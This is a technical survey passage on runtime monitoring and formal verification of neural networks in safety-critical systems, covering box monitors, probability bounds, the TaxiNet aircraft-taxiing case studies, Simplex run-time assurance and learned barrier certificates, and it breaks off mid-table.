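An on-off pattern treats a neuron output of 0.01 the same as an output of 100. A *box monitor* instead stores the lowest and highest value that each neuron produced on the training images, and warns if any neuron's output leaves that range. This check needs only two comparisons per neuron. By contrast, *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) reports that building a decision diagram for a layer of 84 neurons exhausted 8 GB of memory.

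A single box can include a lot of empty space. Wu and colleagues give an example with two neurons and five training points. For three of the points, the first neuron outputs 0.1 or 0.2 and the second outputs between 0.5 and 1.0. For the other two, the first neuron outputs 0.6 and 1.0 and the second outputs 0.2 and 0.3. A box around all five points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second, so it would accept (0.9, 0.9), which is far from every training point. Grouping the first three points and the last two into separate clusters gives two smaller boxes, and both exclude (0.9, 0.9).

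To measure how much space the small boxes save, Wu and colleagues set a *resolution* for the large box by dividing each side into as many intervals as there are points, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 cells here. The small boxes touch 4 and 3 cells, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%. This is higher than their true share of the area, 12.5%, because a cell counts in full if a box touches any part of it. A clustering parameter, τ, controls the number of boxes. A smaller τ produces more clusters and tighter boxes.

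A monitor can also use boxes built around the neuron values of misclassified training images. It accepts an input that lies only in a box built from correctly classified images, reports uncertainty if the input lies in both kinds of box, and rejects everything else. Frequent uncertainty suggests that the boxes are too large or that the network itself does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

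Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for an MNIST classifier with 99.24% test accuracy, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested the monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors rejected very few valid digits but accepted many inputs they should have rejected. Smaller boxes reduced the number of inputs wrongly accepted. In most cases, the monitors rejected more valid digits only when τ fell below 0.1. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, τ made no difference. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for MNIST but usually an earlier one for a clothing classifier, and Wu and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which layer would be best.

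Shrinking the boxes has a limit, because a box around a single training point accepts only that point. The test was also easy, since clothing looks nothing like digits. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan criticise their own use of clothing pictures as the only unfamiliar inputs, and say the field lacks a rigorous way to design and validate such monitors.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) generalises both boxes and on-off patterns by using several bits per neuron to record which interval contains the neuron's value.

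### A box as the assumption of a proof

A box monitor can also make a proof possible for a network that is too large to verify whole. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a method in which the verifier ignores the pixels and the early layers and checks only whether any neuron values inside the box can lead, through the remaining layers, to a forbidden output. If none can, every image whose values fall inside the box produces an acceptable output. In operation, the monitor checks whether each image's values fall inside the box.

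The brake controller from the first section shows how the two parts work together. Suppose that in recorded drives, the speed neuron always output between 0.4 and 1 and the gap neuron between 0 and 0.1. For any outputs in this box, the braking command is at least 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the constraint holds. At the known counterexample, d = 0.3 and v = 0.5, the speed neuron outputs only 0.2, and the monitor warns. It also warns at d = 0.2 and v = 0.55, even though the command there, 0.7, is adequate.

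This works because the forbidden outputs form a fixed set, namely all commands below 0.5. A pedestrian detector's output of "no pedestrian" is wrong only if someone is there, so the method cannot prove that the detector is right about the scene.

### An unfamiliar input is not always an unsafe one

Pattern and box monitors warn about inputs whose neuron activations differ from those recorded on the training data, but the engineer wants to know whether the output is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning they do not come from the training distribution, from inputs that are *out of model scope*, meaning the network's output for them is wrong.

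A network can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly and misclassify familiar ones. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one. The same type of network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on.

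They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts all others. Even when the out-of-distribution images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. It missed more when the images were distorted or adversarial. The missed errors occur on in-distribution images, so a better novelty detector would not catch them.

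Guérin and colleagues also measured how well a box monitor detects errors. Across 54 combinations of network and test set, the monitor caught 75% of errors on average (its *recall*), and 68% of its warnings were correct (its *precision*). Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes, as Cheng and colleagues had done in 2018, raised recall to 77% with almost no change in precision. The test sets contained many unfamiliar, distorted or manipulated images, so errors were much more common than in normal use, where precision would probably be lower.

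Later work has largely adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is in distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check for aircraft, a monitor that discards a prediction if the network's internal values lack the meaningful features the final stage relies on. An image can look normal and produce a confident output without activating any of these features.

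### When a monitor depends on the network

An activation monitor must be adapted to the learned component, so Rueß and Burton's claim that runtime verification needs no such adaptation does not hold for it, although the claim was true of the brake monitor. The monitor's developers need access to the network's internal values and training data, must choose a layer and a value of γ or τ, and must rebuild the stored set whenever they retrain the network. Wu and colleagues describe the use of such monitors as a move from behaviour-based to data-based verification.

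Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a system with both kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The system uses a network to find the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and compares them with fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. Retraining the network does not affect this monitor. Another is a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output. The developers fitted this box monitor to the network's correct detections.

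The fixed limits were useful even before deployment. Dario and colleagues applied them to the 12,212 training images and kept only the 7,868 that were within the operating domain. But the operating domain also requires clear daylight, which this monitor could not check because the images came with no data on weather or lighting. It also cannot detect whether the network has found the runway.

The claim therefore holds when the monitor can measure the constrained quantities independently of the network. This is seldom possible in perception. Dario and colleagues note that redundant sources of observation can sometimes provide such measurements, but that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

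### What a probability bound covers

If a monitor can't recognise every error, it might at least limit how often errors get through. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose a guarantee of this form for a network with a box monitor:

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here err is the probability that the network is wrong on an input drawn from the conditions of use, and ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the developers could be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%.

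The calculation starts with single boxes. Suppose 1,000 new inputs fall into a box and the network classifies all of them correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, then limits the error rate in that box to 3.9% with 95% confidence, and a sharper bound for the case of zero errors gives 0.3%. The inputs must be new because the developers drew the box around images the network had classified correctly, and counting those images again would be circular.

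A second calculation estimates how often future inputs will fall into the boxes. This matters because a monitor that rejects every input makes the network safe but useless. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two calculations into one guarantee for future work.

They acknowledge that such a guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one, which would rule out failures, but consider a deterministic one infeasible in an uncertain environment. A statistical bound applies to the average over many inputs, not to the particular pedestrian in front of the car. It also holds only while the conditions of use match the data. Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that probabilistic claims are hard to certify because real traffic will very probably differ from any test set.

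### Temporal rules over embeddings

The monitors described so far check one image at a time. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) returns to written rules about sequences of events, but defines their conditions with example images instead of physical quantities. A pretrained network converts each camera image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. For example, the engineer supplies reference images of a robot gripper that is not holding an object. The condition "not holding" counts as true when the current embedding lies within a threshold distance of the nearest reference. Operators such as "always" and "eventually" work as in ordinary temporal logic.

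In one example, the rule is "always not holding" and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the last exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation in the frame where the robot grasps the object.

The monitor's verdicts depend on the threshold, which Kapoor and colleagues set from labelled recordings in one of two ways. The first maximises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The second uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes the threshold loose enough to recognise the condition in new recordings with a chosen probability, provided they resemble the labelled ones. In a simple navigation task, the second method raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

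High recall makes the monitor more cautious only if the condition describes a danger, such as being near an obstacle. If the condition describes a safe state that must always hold, a wider threshold makes the monitor miss violations. With a threshold of 0.43, the monitor would have raised no alarm in the example above.

In three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method reached an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two existing embedding monitors. It scored 0.593 on the hardest task, sorting blocks. On recordings of real robots, it scored 0.813, while a vision-language model given the same frames scored 0.390. This comparison is weak evidence against using current vision-language models as monitors, because it covered only five recordings and tested a small model from 2024. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the method's two main limits are that people cannot fully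 interpret its conditions and that it fails when the embeddings do not separate the situations that matter.

### The model's own plan as the specification

Some recent driving models produce a written plan along with a path for the car to follow. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) uses the plan in place of the missing specification. If the plan is "change lane left" but the path stays in the lane, a monitor can detect the error without knowing the correct manoeuvre.

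In one study, researchers collected 150 pairs of plan and path from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, and judged them by hand. A third of the plans were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable plans, 26 came with a path that did not match the plan. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

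The automatic monitor passes the plan and the path to a second AI model, which scores how well they agree. Raw coordinates were not enough, because following a bend can look like a lane change. Adding the path's position relative to the lane improved the results with all four scoring models. The F1 score of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, rose from 0.61 to 0.82. With the added information, it caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, with four false positives. It was less precise at detecting danger, flagging seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

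Speed is another obstacle because the driving model produces a new plan every tenth of a second. One scoring model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds per check. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities without generating text, was the only scoring model that roughly kept up, and its F1 score was 0.65. Yu and colleagues suggest that checking every plan may be unnecessary, because each covers 6.4 seconds and overlaps with the next.

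The larger problem is that the monitor assumes the plan is correct. In these tests, people removed the unreliable plans beforehand, which isn't possible in a moving car. If a model overlooks a pedestrian, outputs the plan "keep lane" and keeps its lane, the path matches the plan. Even among the reliable plans, two of the nine unsafe paths followed the plan exactly, so a perfect consistency check would not have flagged them.

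## Aircraft taxiing by camera: tests, model checking and a run-time guard on one system

Researchers tried most of the methods described so far on different networks, so their results are hard to compare. TaxiNet is an exception, because several teams have analysed it in different ways. Boeing developed this experimental network to guide an aircraft along the centre line of a runway or taxiway. It takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels from a camera on the aircraft and outputs two estimates:

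- the *cross-track error*, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres;
- the *heading error*, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centre line in degrees.

A conventional controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

The camera is the main obstacle to proving this loop safe. Nobody has a formula for the image it will record from a given position, because the image also depends on light, weather and marks on the runway. Each team therefore replaced the camera with something it could analyse.

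### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the flight simulator X-Plane and VerifAI to look for failures in the system. VerifAI is an open-source toolkit that generates test situations, simulates them and monitors each run against a written requirement. Engineers call this search for violations *falsification*.

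Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line at all times. Many of the tests started further out, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed this rule. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres during the first ten seconds and then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

VerifAI searched over six quantities rather than pixels: the aircraft's starting position along and across the runway, its starting angle, the time of day, the cloud type and the amount of rain. X-Plane then produced the matching images. A failure found this way is a situation that could arise on a real runway, unlike an adversarial image with a few altered pixels.

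Failures were easy to find. In about 4,000 randomly chosen runs, the aircraft met the relaxed requirement in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. VerifAI had stored the six quantities and a robustness score for every run, so Fremont and colleagues could plot the scores against each quantity. Three problems stood out:

- *Early morning.* The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centre line in dim light.
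- *A runway intersection.* About 1,450 metres along, another runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. The aircraft veered off the runway there.
- *Clear afternoons.* Performance was poor between 2 and 3 pm without clouds, even though the images were bright and sharp.

The third problem was puzzling until Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they repeated the clear-sky tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is better evidence of the cause than the plots are, because the two sets of tests differ only in the shadows.

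They also checked whether the network or the controller caused the failures. They repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. All the failures therefore came from the network's estimates.

### From 55% to 86%

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size as before.

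| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New, drawn at random from the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, spread evenly over the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with extra images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from covering the test conditions properly. The new networks performed consistently throughout the day, but the first two still failed at the intersection. The third rarely left the runway there, although it typically strayed several metres from the centre line. It also did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway.

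A counterexample is a reliable test case, but retraining on more images of the same failure does not reliably repair the network and can even make it worse. Fremont and colleagues continued training the network that had a rate of 82%, using 20% more images. The rate rose to 85% when the extra images came from the whole range of conditions, but fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection.

The final network still failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. The improvement is also specific to the simulator, because the new training images and the tests came from the same program, runway and range of weather.

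### Replacing the network with a table of its errors

Falsification reveals individual failures, but developers also need to know how a network's ordinary errors add up over many steps. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate this without analysing the network at all. They replace the camera and the network with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often each true situation leads to each estimate. This is the matrix for the heading, from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing:

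| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network estimates "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%, and "left" with probability 30.4%. A second matrix covers the aircraft's position, which Păsăreanu and colleagues divide into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide.

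They combine these probabilities with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement to build a *Markov chain*, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line, and so off the taxiway, or if it has turned more than 35 degrees away from the line. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then computes the probability of either failure within a given number of steps.

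One path through the chain shows how errors accumulate. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight.

1. With probability 26.6%, wrong estimates make the controller steer right. The aircraft moves one band to the right and now points right.
2. With probability 19.9%, the next estimates make the controller hold its course instead of correcting it. The aircraft moves into the outermost band.
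3. With probability 17.2%, the controller holds its course again, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The probability of this path is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths, which takes less than a tenth of a second for the longest horizon tested. The model's size depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the method would work equally well for a network with billions of parameters.

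### A guard that asks for another image

Păsăreanu and colleagues also use the model to find out how much a run-time guard would help. The guard is an activation monitor that stores patterns that accompany errors rather than correct answers. The tool Prophecy ran 5,554 other images through the network and used decision trees to learn rules about neuron values. Whenever an image in that set satisfied one of the rules, the network's estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees.

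In operation, the guard rejects any image that satisfies a rule, and the system takes another image. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts. Pasareanu suggests in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that this could mean handing control to the pilot.

The guard accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images. On the accepted images, the network estimated the correct heading band 76% of the time, compared with 70% on all images, and the correct position band 65.8% of the time, compared with 62.4%. But for aircraft one band to the right of centre, the share of correct position estimates fell from 65.8% to 62.8%.

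The effect on safety can be calculated from the transition probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues publish. The table gives approximate results for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight.

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within 3 steps | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 steps | 21% | 14% |
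| Turns too far within 29 steps | 25% | 13% |

So a modest gain in accuracy removes a large share of the failures, though the remaining risk is far too high for an aircraft. These figures are not comparable with the simulator's 55%, because Fremont and colleagues counted a run as failed at 1.5 metres rather than 8 and started many runs well away from the centre line. The Markov chain also moves in large jumps that do not correspond to a fixed length of time.

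If each new image is an independent draw, the probability of aborting is about one in a million over 29 steps. Each image has a 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million for each estimate. But independence is doubtful for a camera that takes ten pictures from nearly the same place, because a shadow that caused the first rejection will probably still be there in the second picture. A real aircraft with this guard could therefore abort much more often.

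The error probabilities are estimated from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for them, but it could handle only three steps of movement within two hours. The intervals are valid only if the images are representative of the conditions in use and these conditions do not change.

### Bright and dark

Conditions at an airport change, and Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet is much less accurate on dark images than on bright ones. When they divided Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set, the network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. For dark images in which the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network output a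 left heading more often than a straight one (621 images against 499).

Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate confusion matrix for each kind of light. They define a *scenario* as 20 steps in one kind of light and then join scenarios. The table shows the highest probability of failure over two scenarios if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and heading straight.

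| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random | Mixed at random | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the earlier method, which pools all the images. Its 30.7% is about ten times the risk in bright light and slightly more than half the risk in the dark, so it is a poor estimate for either condition. In this model, allowing the system to taxi only in bright light would reduce the risk far more than the guard did in the earlier model.

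The method is fast because it analyses each scenario only once. For every possible starting state, PRISM calculates the probability of failing during the 20 steps and of ending in each other state. Joining two scenarios is then a matrix multiplication. Computing these probabilities took 80 seconds in total, while PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse one sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly.

Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of bright and dark stretches. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that has two properties. If it holds at the start of any scenario, the probability of failure in that scenario is at most ε, and if the aircraft does not fail, the condition holds again at the end. After k scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

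1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Watson and colleagues prove this with ε = 0.01 for bright scenarios alone, so ten scenarios carry a risk of at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the smallest value they report is ε = 0.306. The bound then reaches 84% after five scenarios, which is valid but too high to be reassuring. They advise against taking the absolute figures literally because the model of the aircraft is so simple. The contrast between bright and dark is more trustworthy, since it comes directly from the images.

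### Which wrong estimates are dangerous?

All these probabilities depend on images collected in advance. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid this by assuming nothing about the network. They let it output anything at all and calculate which sequences of outputs would keep the aircraft safe. The calculation has four steps:

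1. Join the models of the controller and the aircraft, leave the network's estimates open and mark the failure states.
2. Work backwards from the failures and mark every state from which the network can no longer prevent one.
3. Merge situations that a monitor could not tell apart from what it observes. If one of them is a failure, treat the whole group as a failure.
4. Forbid every output that leads to a marked state.

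The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption*, which rules out dangerous behaviour without restricting the network more than necessary. Before deriving this assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues check that the system is safe when the estimates are perfect. If it were unsafe even then, no condition on the network could explain the failures or be relied on to prevent them.

The smallest version has three position bands (left, centre and right) and three heading bands. The controller maps the nine possible estimates to three commands: go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft moves into the right band and points right. Then only an estimate that produces a left turn is safe, because going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and another right turn would take its heading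 past 35 degrees. After the left turn, the aircraft is still in the right band but points straight, so going straight is allowed again.

The resulting monitor has seven states. It reads the network's estimates, follows the rules above and stops the system before the controller acts on an estimate that would lead to failure. With 101 position bands, the monitor has 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft. The calculation took 82 seconds.

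This monitor does not need to measure the aircraft's true position. Each command in the model moves the aircraft in exactly one way, so the monitor can work out the position from the starting point and the commands since then. The guarantee therefore holds however large the network's errors are, but it depends entirely on the model of movement. A gust of wind or a slippery patch could put a real aircraft somewhere other than where the monitor's rules imply.

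The monitor also stops the aircraft often. With the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues give for TaxiNet, the monitor has about a 7.7% chance of intervening within the first two estimates. They find that the probability of intervention tends towards 1 over a long run, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Model checking with PRISM confirmed that the monitored system never reaches a failure state, but a system that nearly always stops eventually is of limited use for taxiing.

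The same calculation can also show which of the network's mistakes are harmless in each situation, provided the monitor's observations include the true position. This second use may prove more valuable. If the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, for example, the network can safely place it in the centre or report a straight heading, but not both, because either mistake alone still leads to a left turn. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, Boeing is using conditions like this to work out requirements for the network. Such conditions are easier to meet than a requirement for exact estimates, and testers can check them on individual labelled images.

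### Proofs about generated images

A verifier of the kind used for ACAS Xu can analyze a camera-based system if another network replaces the camera. In work published in 2022, Sydney Katz and three co-authors trained an image generator that produces a runway image from the aircraft's position and angle and a few numbers representing variations in the scene. Joining the generator to the image-based controller gives one larger network with only a few inputs, so the verifier can take a range of positions and cover every image the generator produces for that range.

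Such a proof covers only images that the generator can make. If the generator's training images contained no afternoon shadows, it would probably not produce any, and the proof would leave out one of the failures that Fremont and colleagues found. Păsăreanu and colleagues also criticize the generator approach for giving no guarantee about the real system, because nobody has proved that the generator covers what a real camera would record.

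### Handing control to a simpler system

*Run-time assurance* is a way to use a network that nobody can fully verify. A monitor switches control from the network to a fallback if it detects danger. Engineers call this the *Simplex architecture*, which *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces to work in the 1990s and 2000s by Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University. The network provides good performance in normal operation, while safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which are meant to be simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

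Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes such a system for camera-based taxiing, built at Collins Aerospace. It has four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Calculates the cross-track error from GPS velocity | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
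| Inertial | Calculates the cross-track error from measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To let the system recover after an intervention |

The first three estimate the same quantity as TaxiNet without using a neural network. A selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. Errors in velocity and acceleration add up over time, so the system uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position and starts the inertial monitor from the best available estimate.

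Using different kinds of monitors matters because some failures could affect several monitors at once. At the intersection where TaxiNet veered off, the runway's markings were obscured, so a monitor that looks for the centre line might fail there too. GPS and inertial measurements do not depend on markings. The confidence monitor has a narrower role than the activation monitors of the previous section. It helps decide when the network may resume, while the other monitors provide evidence that the aircraft is in the right place.

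A contingency manager turns the chosen estimate into one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The fallback is to brake rather than switch to a second way of steering. Cofer's team automatically generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they are correct. These proofs cover the small program that makes the safety decisions, not the network.

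The team tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. He gives no failure rates or number of runs, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how reliably. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) likewise presents the system as a demonstration of how several technologies could ensure safe operation.

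### Switching early enough to stop

An aircraft keeps moving while it brakes, so a monitor that reacts only after the aircraft has left the taxiway reacts too late. Cofer's contingency manager therefore predicts where the aircraft would stop and bases its command on that position.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the aircraft points 10 degrees away from the centre line, and its brakes take one second to respond and then slow it at 2 m/s². At a speed of v m/s, it travels v + v²/4 metres before stopping, and about 17% of that distance is sideways.

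| Speed | Distance to stop | Sideways movement | Latest safe switch, for an 8-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 35 m | 6.1 m | 1.9 m from the centre line |
| 5 m/s | 11.25 m | 2.0 m | 6.0 m from the centre line |

An aircraft that is 3 metres from the centre line at this angle can no longer stop in time at 10 m/s, but at 5 m/s it has plenty of room. The SLOW command therefore shortens the stopping distance, which allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall. It also avoids unnecessary stops on the runway, which are themselves hazardous.

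The switching point must also allow for the monitor's error. If its estimate can be wrong by 1 metre, the aircraft travelling at 10 m/s has to brake when the estimate reaches 0.9 metres, and small routine deviations would then trigger the brakes. A less accurate monitor therefore makes the system less useful, even if the system remains safe.

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) extend VerifAI to learn monitors that can predict some dangers before the aircraft has strayed at all. They simulate many runs, cut the recordings into short segments and label each by whether the aircraft stays close enough to the centre line over the next n steps. The developers choose n to cover the time the fallback needs. A learning algorithm then searches the segments for signs that the aircraft will stray too far.

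The segments may contain only information that the aircraft can measure reliably in operation. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues suggest using the weather and the time of day, and advise against relying on the camera images or the network's own output. They give a long stretch of skid marks as an example of a useful sign. The aircraft can recover from a small patch, but a long stretch may cause a series of errors, so the monitor should switch before the aircraft drifts.

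Such a monitor is itself a learned component, and it can miss dangers that never occurred in the simulations. That weakens the original argument for Simplex, which relies on a monitor simple enough to verify. Cofer raises the concern more generally, asking whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS can measure the aircraft's position and stopping is usually safe. Cofer lists landing and take-off decisions as further problems for the project, and an aircraft about to touch down cannot use stopping as its fallback.

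## Learned safety certificates: the same condition checked in advance and in operation

The taxiing aircraft had to brake early because, from some positions and speeds, braking could no longer keep it on the taxiway. A *safety certificate* identifies the states from which a system will stay safe. A state is the list of quantities, such as position and speed, that determine what the system does next, and the certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state. The best-known kind is the *barrier certificate*, whose sign separates the unsafe states from a region that the controlled system can never leave.

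Many recent certificates are neural networks, so engineers have to check them too. Researchers have done this with a verifier before deployment and with a monitor during operation.

### Two conditions on a single step

Let x be the current state, f(x) the state one step later under the controller, and h(x) ≤ 0 the safety constraint. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require two things of a certificate V:

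if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0 (constraint satisfaction)
if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0 (forward invariance)

If V(x) ≤ 0 at the start, then by forward invariance V(x) ≤ 0 still holds after one step, and therefore after every later step. By constraint satisfaction, all these states are safe. The conditions together cover a run of any length, although each concerns at most one step. If the certificate is proved and the model is correct, a monitor can confirm an "always" constraint as soon as V(x) ≤ 0.

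A hypothetical balancing robot illustrates this in one dimension. Its state is its tilt x, and it falls if x exceeds 1 in either direction, so h(x) = |x| − 1. In each step, gravity increases the tilt by half, and the motor reduces it by |x|, up to a maximum of 0.3. For tilts above 0.3, the next tilt is therefore 1.5x − 0.3.

| Certificate V(x) | Tilts it declares safe | Largest tilt one step later | Result |
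|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| − 0.5 | up to 0.5 | 0.45 | valid |
| \|x\| − 0.6 | up to 0.6 | 0.60 | valid, with no margin |
| \|x\| − 0.8 | up to 0.8 | 0.90 | invalid |

Checking the safety constraint alone is not enough, because the robot satisfies it at a tilt of 0.8 but then tilts to 0.9 and 1.05 and falls.

A *Lyapunov function* proves stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state. The function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls as the system moves. For the robot, |x| is a Lyapunov function for all tilts below 0.6. For example, a tilt of 0.5 falls to 0.45, then 0.375, then 0.26.

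### One network for the robot, the controller and the certificate

For a system with several state variables, engineers can rarely guess a valid certificate. Yang and colleagues train a network to approximate the largest value that h reaches on a run starting at x. If that value is at most zero, the run is safe forever. But a small approximation error near the edge of the region can violate either condition, so both must be proved for the trained network.

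A standard verifier takes a single network, so Yang and colleagues join the parts into one. To check forward invariance, they build a network that takes the state x and outputs V(x) and V(f(x)). It computes the second output by passing x through the controller, the model of the system's motion and a second copy of the certificate. A violation is any state where the first output is at most zero and the second is positive. For constraint satisfaction, the second output is h(x) instead.

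The balancing robot fits this scheme exactly. Its limited motor command is ReLU(x + 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.3) − 0.3, and |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the joined function is an ordinary ReLU network with one input. The verifier must check every state in a bounded range, whereas most robustness checks cover only a small neighbourhood of one image.

The solver that Yang and colleagues use cannot easily handle strict inequalities, so they have it search for V(f(x)) ≥ 0 instead of V(f(x)) > 0. For the certificate |x| − 0.6, it could return x = 0.6 as a counterexample even though the robot would stay at that tilt. They expect such cases to be rare, and shrinking the region slightly usually avoids them.

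The encoding also requires the controller, the motion and the constraint to be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. If the real motion isn't piecewise linear, developers can train another network to imitate it, but the proof then applies to that network rather than the real motion.

A certificate can provably satisfy both conditions and still be useless. A function that is positive everywhere satisfies them because it classifies no state as safe. In practice, when Yang and colleagues retrained certificates on counterexamples, the safe region tended to shrink and sometimes disappeared. To counter this, they used the fact that a state is safe if it satisfies the constraint and leads into the safe region in one step. For the robot, a tilt of 0.53 leads to 0.495, so training can extend the region from 0.5 to 0.53. Repeating this brings the boundary ever closer to 0.6.

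### Proofs of certificates in the 2026 competition

Yang and colleagues contributed the cersyve benchmark to the verification competition. For each of nine control tasks with two to six state variables, it provides a certificate before and after retraining. Ladner and colleagues report results for 12 instances, of which six hold and six fail.

| Tool | Proved, of 6 | Refuted, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
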